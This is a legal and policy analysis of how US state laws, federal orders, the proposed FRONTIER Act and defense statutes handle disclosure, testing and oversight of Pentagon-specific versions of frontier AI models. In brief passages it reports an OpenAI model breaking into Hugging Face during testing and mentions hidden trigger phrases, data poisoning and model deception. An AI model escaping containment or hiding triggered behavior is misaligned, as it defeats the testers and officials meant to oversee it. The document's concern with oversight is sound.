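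### Preemption and intergovernmental immunity

Even a clear duty under state law can be unenforceable, because the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over state law. Courts have derived two limits on states from this clause. Under preemption, a state law cannot be enforced if Congress has displaced it or if it obstructs Congress's goals. Under intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against it or its contractors.

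In a December 2025 executive order, the Trump administration directed the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with restrictive ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026). The White House has also asked Congress to preempt such laws. Cooley advised developers that the California and New York acts remain binding until Congress or a court intervenes.

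Immunity bears more directly on Pentagon contracts. In *The Boeing Company v. Raphael* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, struck down SB 990, a state law on cleaning up a former nuclear and rocket laboratory near Los Angeles. The Department of Energy had hired Boeing to remove radioactive contamination there. California required the site to be clean enough for a subsistence farmer to live entirely on its crops and animals. Meeting that standard for groundwater could have taken 50,000 years.

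The court found that California was dictating how Boeing did its federal work and replacing the federal cleanup standard with its own. SB 990 also discriminated, because it set stricter rules for this one site than for the rest of the state. An equivalent AI law would require only the Pentagon's version of a model to refuse certain requests.

In *The GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit considered California's ban on private detention centers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement relied on private companies for nearly all its detention space in the state. The court held, by eight votes to three, that the challengers would probably win because the ban gave California a "virtual power of review" over whom the agency could hire. The dissenters agreed that the ban seriously interfered with federal work, but argued that Supreme Court precedent limits federal immunity from state law to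 cases of direct regulation or discrimination, and that California was regulating only contractors.

The majority still left states plenty of room to regulate, since it distinguished laws that make federal work more expensive from laws that control it. States may tax federal contractors like anyone else, and the Supreme Court had allowed New York to enforce a construction safety rule against a builder working for the federal government.

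A duty to disclose looks much more like these permitted laws. SB 53 doesn't control which developer the Pentagon hires or what a model must do, and it treats frontier developers alike whether or not they work for the government. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the state required liquor suppliers to report any liquor they shipped to a military base. The Supreme Court split over a labeling rule, but no justice would have struck down the reporting requirement. The Ninth Circuit also upheld state inspections of immigration detention facilities, and such inspections are more intrusive than a requirement to post a report on a website.

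The comparison with liquor is limited because a report on a targeting model could help an enemy. If California insisted on publishing classified details, it would be interfering with military operations and would very probably lose in court. SB 53's provisions on redactions and federal contracts make that conflict unlikely, which helps the law survive a challenge, though they also weaken it as oversight. This is an interpretation of the precedents, none of which involved an AI model.

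New York's law is more exposed to challenge because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that a state could not require a license from a builder on a federal project. New York could answer that its filing requirement doesn't test whether a company is fit to do the work. That defense is reasonable for an administrative form, but it would be much weaker if the state blocked a delivery to the Pentagon because the form was missing. Ninth Circuit decisions also don't bind the federal courts in New York.

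Where the work is done could also matter. The Boeing opinion cites a Supreme Court rule that shields federally owned facilities performing federal functions from direct state regulation, even when a contractor runs them. A developer that fine-tuned a model in a Pentagon data center would therefore have a better immunity argument than one that did the same work in its own data center.

Both states also penalize a large developer for not following its own framework, which is closer to regulating how a contractor performs. If the Pentagon ordered Google to remove a filter that Google's framework required, a state could argue that Google had chosen the standard itself, whereas California had imposed the cleanup standard on Boeing. But the state would still be punishing Google for delivering what the Pentagon had ordered. In California, the exception for federal contracts might settle the matter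 if the right Google company had signed the contract. In New York, a court would probably have to decide the constitutional question.

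## What federal civilian agencies are told

No federal law requires a developer to tell a civilian agency that it has made a special model for the Pentagon. From late 2023 until January 2025, an executive order required reports on the largest models, with no exception for models trained for the government. Current federal reviews are voluntary, and the NSA, part of the Defense Department, decides which models the newest one covers. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a new duty to report, in confidence if national security requires it.

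### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its reporting section relied on the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic, because that act also lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defense. The order required the Commerce Department to make any company that was developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" report its training plans, who held the model's weights and how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

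The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined a dual-use model as one that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating powerful cyberattacks, or that "could be easily modified" to do so. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse, so a developer couldn't have excluded a military model by showing that it refused dangerous requests.

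The reporting section also applied to government work. If a company had trained a model for the Pentagon with computation above the threshold, it would have had to report the model to the Commerce Department, which was not a party to the contract. The section was less clear about fine-tuning, because it did not specify whether a fine-tuned model's total included the computation used to train the original. The order dealt with the military's own use of AI separately, through a national security memorandum.

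In September 2024 the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed making the reporting duty a permanent regulation in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have had to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements on the Development, Acquisition or Possession* lists development work, cybersecurity and red-team results among the required contents. The bureau planned to collect the information through its industrial base surveys (Barker, *Commerce BIS Proposes Rule to Require Reporting from Companies*).

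The proposed trigger for reporting was a single training run above 10^26 operations, which a typical fine-tune for a defense contract would not have reached. The follow-up questions were more promising, because a company already reporting on its commercial model would have had to answer if an official asked whether it had also made a military version.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Lewis Brisbois, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, 2026), and Commerce never finished the rule. A second order that month revoked other policies that the administration considered barriers to innovation (reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack). The first revocation ended Commerce's instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could restore the reporting duty without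 new legislation as long as the act remained in force.

### The June 2026 order

The administration partly reversed course on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The administration had considered mandatory reviews of new models but dropped the idea, according to the Miami Herald. The order expressly rules out using its section on frontier models to require a license or permit for releasing one.

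The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking and other cyber tasks. The NSA director decides whether a model's score makes it a "covered frontier model," after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and others. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," and may let officials help choose those partners.

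The order does not mention government versions. Its timetable assumes that the developer plans to release the model to someone else after the government has seen it, but a developer that made a model only for the Pentagon might not plan any such release. The word "other" suggests that the government is a trusted partner, so delivering a model to the military looks more like the government access that the order encourages than like a release that should follow a review. The order also does not provide for a repeat assessment after a developer changes the model. A company could volunteer a fine-tuned version, but it could instead have the public model assessed and later deliver a retrained one without another assessment.

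The benchmarks measure only cyber abilities, so they would miss some changes anyway. If a model learned more about nerve agents from classified weapons reports, its score might not change.

The NSA is probably better than any civilian agency at judging whether a model can break into a network. It is also a likely customer for such a model, and had reportedly begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos two months before the order. The Treasury and CISA helped design the process, and the order requires the NSA to consult several civilian officials. But it gives none of them a veto over the NSA's decision, and it does not require anyone to inform Congress or the public.

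The order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate." The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers may get limited insight into how the government evaluates their models and would have little ability to contest a designation.

Defense contractors may feel less free than other companies to decline a "voluntary" review. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment and predicts that it will have "mandatory implications." Tucker reported that by August, technology companies were offering the government safety ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. A company that wants more Pentagon work has good reason to cooperate with an NSA review, but the Pentagon, which is the source of that pressure, is also its customer.

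### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a better candidate for an outside check because it is part of the Commerce Department and does not buy models for the military. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The June order's assessments may build on this work. CAISI's tests could detect the nerve agent problem that a cyber benchmark would miss.

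The first agreements date from August 2024, when the center was called the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and it promised them feedback on possible safety improvements. It later published results for some models, including an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in joint reports with its British counterpart. The 2024 announcement did not commit the companies to submit versions that only the government would use. For example, a copy of Claude fine-tuned for a classified network has no public release and is arguably not a major new model.

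| | June 2026 order | CAISI agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Models with advanced cyber abilities, if the developer takes part | Major new models from companies with an agreement |
| When | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before release, and also afterward under the 2024 agreements |
| Who sees the results | The NSA and other officials, and the developer "as appropriate" | CAISI and the developer, and sometimes the public |
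| Government versions | Not mentioned | No public commitment |
| Later fine-tunes | Not mentioned | No public commitment |

CAISI may well have tested government versions of models without announcing it, and its staff could do so more easily than a private evaluator if they had clearances. But CAISI can't require developers to submit a model for testing or delay its delivery.

The center's position is also rather weak, because it exists by administrative decision. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish the center in law and authorize money for it. The House Science Committee approved the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The law would make it harder for a future Commerce secretary to close the center, but would not by itself make the testing compulsory.

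### The budget office's rules for agencies

Some federal rules apply to the agencies that use AI rather than to the companies that make it. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it.

The first memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment. The memorandum also requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The second requires contracts to bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent. This rule addresses the fine-tuning problem because it lets a civilian agency refuse to have its files used to train a product that other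 people use.

Both memoranda exclude AI that is a component of a national security system. The rules could therefore apply to Gemini in a Treasury office but not on a classified network. Any limit on reusing the government's data there has to come from the contract or from secrecy law.

M-25-21 exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the inventory requirement altogether, so the public inventories leave out more than national security systems. If a Treasury clerk uses Gemini to sort letters, Treasury has to list that use publicly. The Pentagon does not have to list the same use on GenAI.mil, even though sorting letters has nothing to do with a national security system. Outsiders must rely on press releases and leaks to learn what the Pentagon's general workforce does with ChatGPT.

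A complete inventory would be less useful for overseeing the models themselves, because each entry describes a task, such as summarizing medical claims. An agency could leave the entry unchanged after the vendor replaced the model's weights.

### Which models the FRONTIER Act would cover

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. Its five original cosponsors include the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a much longer June draft, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

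The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) largely follows California's definitions of a frontier model and of deployment, including the running total of computation. It adds that the developer must make the model available "in interstate or foreign commerce." A sale to the Pentagon almost certainly meets that requirement, since courts read interstate commerce very broadly. The bill has no general exemption for defense or intelligence work. Like California, it excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from catastrophic risk, but it ties that risk to the developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. That wording makes it harder to argue that fine-tuning in a company's data center is a federal activity.

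The compute threshold could become a serious weakness. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review it at least every two years but could only raise it. Most Claude models released in 2026 were below 10^26, so Congress would have to pass another law for the system to cover models like them and the government versions built on them. The bill is also about as unclear as California's law on the position of integrators.

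### Confidential reports to Commerce

The bill would require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer could postpone publication if it deploys the model under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons, but it would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time the customer gets the model.

This would address the problem of unreported government versions more directly than any measure so far. A model that stayed on classified networks would never be publicly reported, but a civilian official with no part in the contract would know that it existed, what it was for and how it had performed in the developer's risk assessments. A developer that knowingly lied in the report could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued.

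The bill does not explain how a developer should send classified information to Commerce. It has no exception for conflicting contracts, so a secrecy clause alone shouldn't excuse a developer, but the laws on classified information would still apply. In practice, the Under Secretary would need a clearance and the Pentagon's cooperation. The Under Secretary would report to the Commerce secretary, who answers to the same president as the defense secretary. State attorneys general can sign up to receive incident reports, but not the confidential reports on new models.

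Whether a fine-tuned model needs a report depends on the bill's awkward definition of a substantial modification, which is a significant change in "how such model is deployed" that calls for a new risk assessment. If Google loosened Gemini's filters for a classified network, that could qualify, though the same change probably wouldn't require a new report in California. Retraining Gemini on intelligence reports might not qualify, because it would change the model but not how it is deployed.

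The sponsors almost certainly did not intend this, and another definition supports the opposite reading. The compute rule refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification," and "other" implies that fine-tuning is a substantial modification too. A regulator could also treat a fine-tuned model as simply "new." The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria, and those criteria would probably settle the question for most government versions.

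### Audits and emergency orders

The bill would also require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a private, federally licensed verification organization to assess at least every six months whether their precautions were adequate.

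Auditors and verification organizations would have different access to secret work. For the yearly audit, a developer may impose security protocols to protect national security, such as making the auditor read documents on site. The equivalent clause for verification organizations allows protocols only for trade secrets and business information. A developer could break the bill's access rule by refusing to show such an organization a classified model, or break secrecy law by showing it to people without clearances. The organization must describe any material limit on its access in its report, so Commerce would at least learn that the organization could not examine something.

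The Commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order suspending a developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would automatically cover any fine-tuned version, however much computation the fine-tuning used, and any model that developers later trained substantially on the original's outputs. This would close the gap for distilled models, but only after an emergency. The order could stop OpenAI from supplying a dangerous model, but because the bill is aimed at developers, it is doubtful that the secretary could make the Pentagon switch off a copy it already had. The secretary would have to notify the commerce and judiciary committees in Congress within three days, but the bill doesn't include the armed services and intelligence committees, whose members would know most about the military's use of the model.

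### What would remain of state law

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what California and New York require. A state could argue that "new" exempts existing laws, but the ban on enforcement suggests that Congress would mean to displace those too.

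| Question about a government version | California law now | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the report on a new model? | The public, with redactions | The Under Secretary, while the deployment stays confidential |
| Can a federal contract override the report? | Yes, if the two strictly conflict | The bill has no such exception |
| Must an outsider audit the developer? | No | Yes, if the developer is large |
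| When must the developer report a safety incident? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Are whistleblowers protected? | Yes | The bill has no such provision |

California's whistleblower rules would probably survive, because the preemption clause concerns what developers disclose, not how they treat employees who go to the authorities. State laws that apply to all businesses would survive too.

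The exchange looks favorable in theory for government versions. A California report might contain little except redactions, and a contract could cancel it, whereas Commerce would receive the report itself. But the public would lose even the redacted notice that a separate version existed. The outcome would be far worse if Congress kept the preemption clause and exempted defense work, which the Pentagon could easily request during negotiations. No state or federal official would then receive a report on a new military model under a frontier AI law. The remaining checks would be the developer's own framework, the contract, the military's internal tests and whatever an employee was willing to reveal.

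### Arguments over the bill and its status

The sponsors argue that one national standard would give developers clear rules and spare them a patchwork of state laws. Franklin also stresses that the bill would affect only a handful of companies. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan made a related case for the June draft in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), arguing that the draft would make the best state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers national standards.

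Most of the criticism of that draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was about its preemption of state laws. The draft would have suspended, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could displace three state laws on frontier developers, in California, New York and Illinois. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

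The Institute for Law & AI took a position between the two camps, calling the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but recommending against passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July bill partly meets these conditions. Its preemption clause names specific subjects, and the emergency orders are a strong federal power. But the clause has no expiry date, so a state could not step back in after three years if Commerce enforced the law poorly. The sponsors also dropped the draft's whistleblower section, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes as similar to California's. Its removal is a loss for oversight of classified work, where an employee may be the only person who knows about a problem and wants to report it.

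In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pushed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and for new language in it on containing AI systems, after an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still not law in early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

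## How defense and intelligence bodies check these models, and who checks them

Without a law like the FRONTIER Act, the government's own rules are the main ones that apply to a model on a classified network. Most of them limit what officials may do with AI, and few require anyone to reassess a model after its developer changes it. The most promising exception is a 2025 law that requires the Pentagon to assess its widely used AI systems by January 2028. Pentagon officials will conduct the assessment, though they must brief Congress on their progress.

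### The 2024 framework and its replacement

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, along with a framework for managing AI risks in national security systems. *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center study by Toh and Ayoub (2026), explains that the rules depended on how an agency used AI. The framework prohibited a few uses, such as inferring a person's emotional state, unless the agency had a "lawful and justified reason." It classed others as high-impact, including labeling someone a terrorist or tracking a person for military action using only biometric markers. Agencies had to keep an inventory of high-impact uses, assess their effects, test the systems and try to reduce bias.

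The framework covered models only indirectly, through the ways agencies used them. An agency that tested a system for labeling people as terrorists would also have tested the model inside it. But if analysts used Claude to summarize reports and Anthropic then retrained it on intercepted messages, the framework would have given the agency no obvious reason to test it again, because the analysts' use of it would not have changed. Toh and Ayoub found that the memorandum also left agencies to decide how the limits on collecting Americans' information applied to training a model.

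Outsiders had almost no role in oversight. Agencies did not have to give their inventories to Congress or report to it on their compliance. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards for a year if they would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations," and could renew the waiver indefinitely.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new document has no equivalent framework. That is correct, but the gap may be temporary, because Trump gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. They were to follow the civilian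 rules in M-25-21 where appropriate, and copying those on high-impact AI would restore much of what Trump had rescinded. It is unclear from public sources whether officials met the deadline.

Trump's memorandum contains one rule about changes to the model itself, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system that national security staff depend on. This addresses the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic could alter Claude by retraining it. But the rule protects only the customer, because a developer that retrained a model at the Pentagon's request would already have the necessary approval, and neither would have to tell anyone else.

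The same provision bars companies from being able to "prevent use of" such a system. OpenAI says it runs its own classifiers on its classified deployment, and a classifier that blocks a prompt arguably prevents a use. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though an agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year. If officials read the provision strictly, they could treat the technical safeguards OpenAI cites in defense of its deal as a reason to end it.

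Agencies must also set up exchanges for sharing data and models across their networks. One agency could then fine-tune a model for a narrow purpose and another could use it for something else, in which case the first agency's tests might be a poor guide to its performance.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had separate rules for autonomous weapons since 2012, and last updated them in January 2023. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Senior officials must normally review such a weapon twice. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, list the reviewers:

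| Stage | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Before use in operations | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |

Emil Michael, who also negotiated with Anthropic over its limits on autonomous weapons, is therefore one of the first-stage reviewers. The reviewers ask whether commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explains that it can be enough for someone to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own, without a person approving each shot.

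The directive can apply to a frontier model that is part of a weapon. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for technology to direct drone swarms. Toh and Ayoub report that one successful team, led by the software company Applied Intuition, planned to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for machines. If the finished system counts as an autonomous weapon, the reviewers should examine the model's part in it. Retraining the model would change the weapon, so the directive's testing standards should apply again.

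The directive probably doesn't cover a chatbot that ranks targets for an officer, because the chatbot isn't a weapon. Toh and Ayoub concluded that the 2024 framework seemed to cover software for identifying targets, and that the directive applied instead if the software could also strike them. Trump has since rescinded the framework, so targeting software such as Maven may fall under neither, unless officials have issued the new governance policy and it covers such software. This gap probably matters more than the directive's loopholes, since the military has reportedly used Claude to identify targets in Iran.

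Those loopholes are still substantial. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an "urgent military need," which the directive doesn't define. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever needed the senior review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true. The 2023 version also weakened the testing standard, from tests that "ensure" a system is robust enough to minimize failures to tests that give "sufficient confidence" that it is.

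Trump's memorandum gave Hegseth until September 3 to update the directive and requires him to review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. Under the defense act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why.

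### How the Pentagon tests models

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy put speed first, with the slogan "speed wins" and the claim that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik and colleagues). "Alignment" is AI researchers' term for getting a model to do what people intend. In March, six Democratic senators led by Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI that the strategy was "conspicuously silent" on governance and disregarded technical testing (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

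Trump's June memorandum calls for "rigorous" testing measures and gave the Pentagon, the NSA and the director of national intelligence until October 3 to submit standard methods of testing AI. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the methods before publication. Both officials are outside the Pentagon but answer to the same president. Their approval of a method would not show how a particular version of Gemini had performed.

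The Pentagon has weakened its most independent testers. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of major weapons systems, separately from the officials who buy them. Hegseth halved the office's staff in 2025 and ended all its contractor support, although the office was responsible for 268 systems. The Pentagon then asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

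The cuts affect frontier models less directly than they affect weapons. A language model that reaches the military through a cloud service isn't a major weapons system, so the office may never have examined Claude or ChatGPT even with a full staff. But it is the natural place for an independent check on such models, and it now has fewer people. The cuts could already affect the testing of weapons that contain a model.

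The Pentagon already had trouble checking AI suppliers before the cuts. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked vendors to fill in worksheets about how they tested their systems and prevented tampering. A review the next year found that contractors often left out even basic details about how their algorithms worked, and that the department lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to assess compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor." In 2025 the unit removed the guidelines behind the worksheets from its website.

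After the Pentagon announced its 2025 agreements with the four frontier developers, a reporter asked whether it had tested their models beforehand. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, a defense official said the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototype work, but declined to say more. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told the outlet that proper testing takes much longer than the Pentagon had taken to make the awards, and concluded that the models had "clearly not been appropriately assessed."

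Khlaaf's conclusion went somewhat beyond the evidence, since the department had refused to say what it had done. The California court later found that the Pentagon and the cloud providers tested each new Claude model before using it, so the department was not relying only on Anthropic's word. But Khlaaf also said that military and safety-critical systems have always required an independent assessment. That criticism is better supported, since the testers were the customer and its cloud providers.

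Toh and Ayoub's evidence of failures includes a report that Maven's software recognized tanks about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% in snow, whereas soldiers managed 84%. These results show why examiners should test a model under the conditions in which soldiers will use it, and why a good score on a public benchmark isn't enough. But they come from image recognition software, so they don't show that a current language model is bad at intelligence work.

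Examiners are also limited by what the developer gives them. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop in 2025, "we do not share our model weights." Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the government could do far more with the weights than with access to the model alone. It could study a model's internal activity, as Arditi and colleagues did, or retrain a copy to see whether dangerous abilities emerge. Without the weights, examiners mostly have to ask questions and score the answers, which may miss behavior that depends on a hidden trigger phrase.

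### What the 2026 defense act requires

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the Pentagon and often includes measures that could not pass on their own. The act for fiscal year 2026 is Public Law 119-60 (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Five of its provisions concern how defense and intelligence agencies check AI.

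| Section | What it requires | Main date | Does it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1533 | A common framework for assessing AI models, then assessments of major AI systems | January 1, 2028, for the assessments | Yes, if the system is widely used and operational |
| 1513 | Security standards for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI | June 16, 2026, for a status update to Congress | Its security, but not its abilities |
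| 1535 | A committee of senior officials to write policy on advanced AI | January 31, 2027, for a report to Congress | Only through later policy |
| 1061 | Notice to the defense committees of waivers of Directive 3000.09 | 30 days after each waiver | Only if the model is part of a weapon |
| 6602 | Tracking by each intelligence agency of its AI's efficacy, safety and accountability | Continuing | Possibly |

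Section 1533 comes closest to a check on government versions of these models. It requires a team led by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer to write an assessment framework by June 1, 2027. The framework must cover testing, security, performance standards and "development documentation," which could include a record of how a developer fine-tuned a model for the military.

The duty to assess applies only to "major" systems, those with at least 500 Pentagon users a year. It also excludes systems used solely for research, development or testing that the department hasn't deployed in operations. ChatGPT Mil almost certainly qualifies as a major system, but a model trained on intercepted messages and used by 60 analysts would not. Basumallik and colleagues warn that these exclusions may cover the most advanced and consequential AI the department uses. The framework might still apply to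 smaller systems, but the act doesn't specify how.

A specialized model could still be part of a major system. If the Pentagon put the analysts' model inside a platform with thousands of users, the act would require an assessment of the platform, and a thorough assessment should include the model. The act would not require an assessment if the Pentagon ran the same weights as a separate system on a separate network. The number of people with access is a poor measure of the danger, since a small team could use a model to plan cyberattacks.

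The schedule is also slow. All four prototype agreements are due to end by mid-July 2027, so the companies could finish their work before section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess anything. By then the developers will probably have replaced the models several times. The act sets no passing score, and the Pentagon will decide what counts as acceptable. However, it must brief the defense committees within 30 days of major milestones, which gives them regular chances to ask about progress.

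Section 1513 covers the security of AI systems, including protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. That protection would be useful for a model trained on military documents. The Pentagon must apply the standards to contractors through its procurement rules or by "other similar action." The 2025 prototype agreements are exempt from most procurement rules, so the department may have to write the standards into each agreement.

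The committee on advanced AI must recommend how to govern the technology and keep people in charge of appropriate decisions. The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026, to set it up, but by the end of June there was no public evidence that it had. The act gives the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. In March, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked for a briefing on the committee, and his request may do more to keep it active than anything in the act.

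Section 6602 requires intelligence agencies to track the safety and accountability of AI, according to Lawfare. This could help an NSA analyst notice that a new version of a model had become less reliable. But each agency does its own tracking, so the requirement does not by itself involve anyone outside the agency.

### The unfinished 2027 act

The defense bill for 2027 would go further, but Congress had apparently not passed it by early December 2026. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House approved its version 216 to 212 on July 22. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version. The disputes in both chambers were mainly about the war in Iran. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's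 draft. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo on the new command discussed what Hegseth could do if Congress did not pass legislation.

The Senate committee's draft would put the directive's review process for autonomous weapons into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to make sure these systems worked against enemies who adapt. The proposed budget cut could leave the Director's office without the staff to do this.

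The draft would also create a store of data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon would have to tell Congress about incidents and share details of its AI safety testing. If that requirement extends beyond weapons, the committees could get their first regular information about how military versions of commercial models perform.

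The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and would require procedures for identifying the commander responsible for a use of force. The House Armed Services subcommittee's text also lists a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models.

Two other Senate bills show how Congress could write a rule about the model itself. The published text of S. 4656, which had not become law, lists "materially concerning model behavior," such as deception or a greater ability to help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Fine-tuning could cause any of these changes even if soldiers kept using the model in the same way. S. 4697, also before Congress, defines covered AI to include systems designed, tested or developed "on behalf of" the department. That would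 make it hard for a company to argue that the law didn't cover a model still being trained in the company's own data center.

### Committees, auditors and whistleblowers

Congress has the strongest claim to check the Pentagon from outside. The armed services committees write the annual defense act, the intelligence committees oversee agencies such as the NSA, and members can receive classified information. The committees are entitled to several kinds of report, most of them about weapons. Besides the waiver notices, the Pentagon must send the defense committees annual reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. No equivalent rule requires it to tell them when OpenAI delivers a model with new weights.

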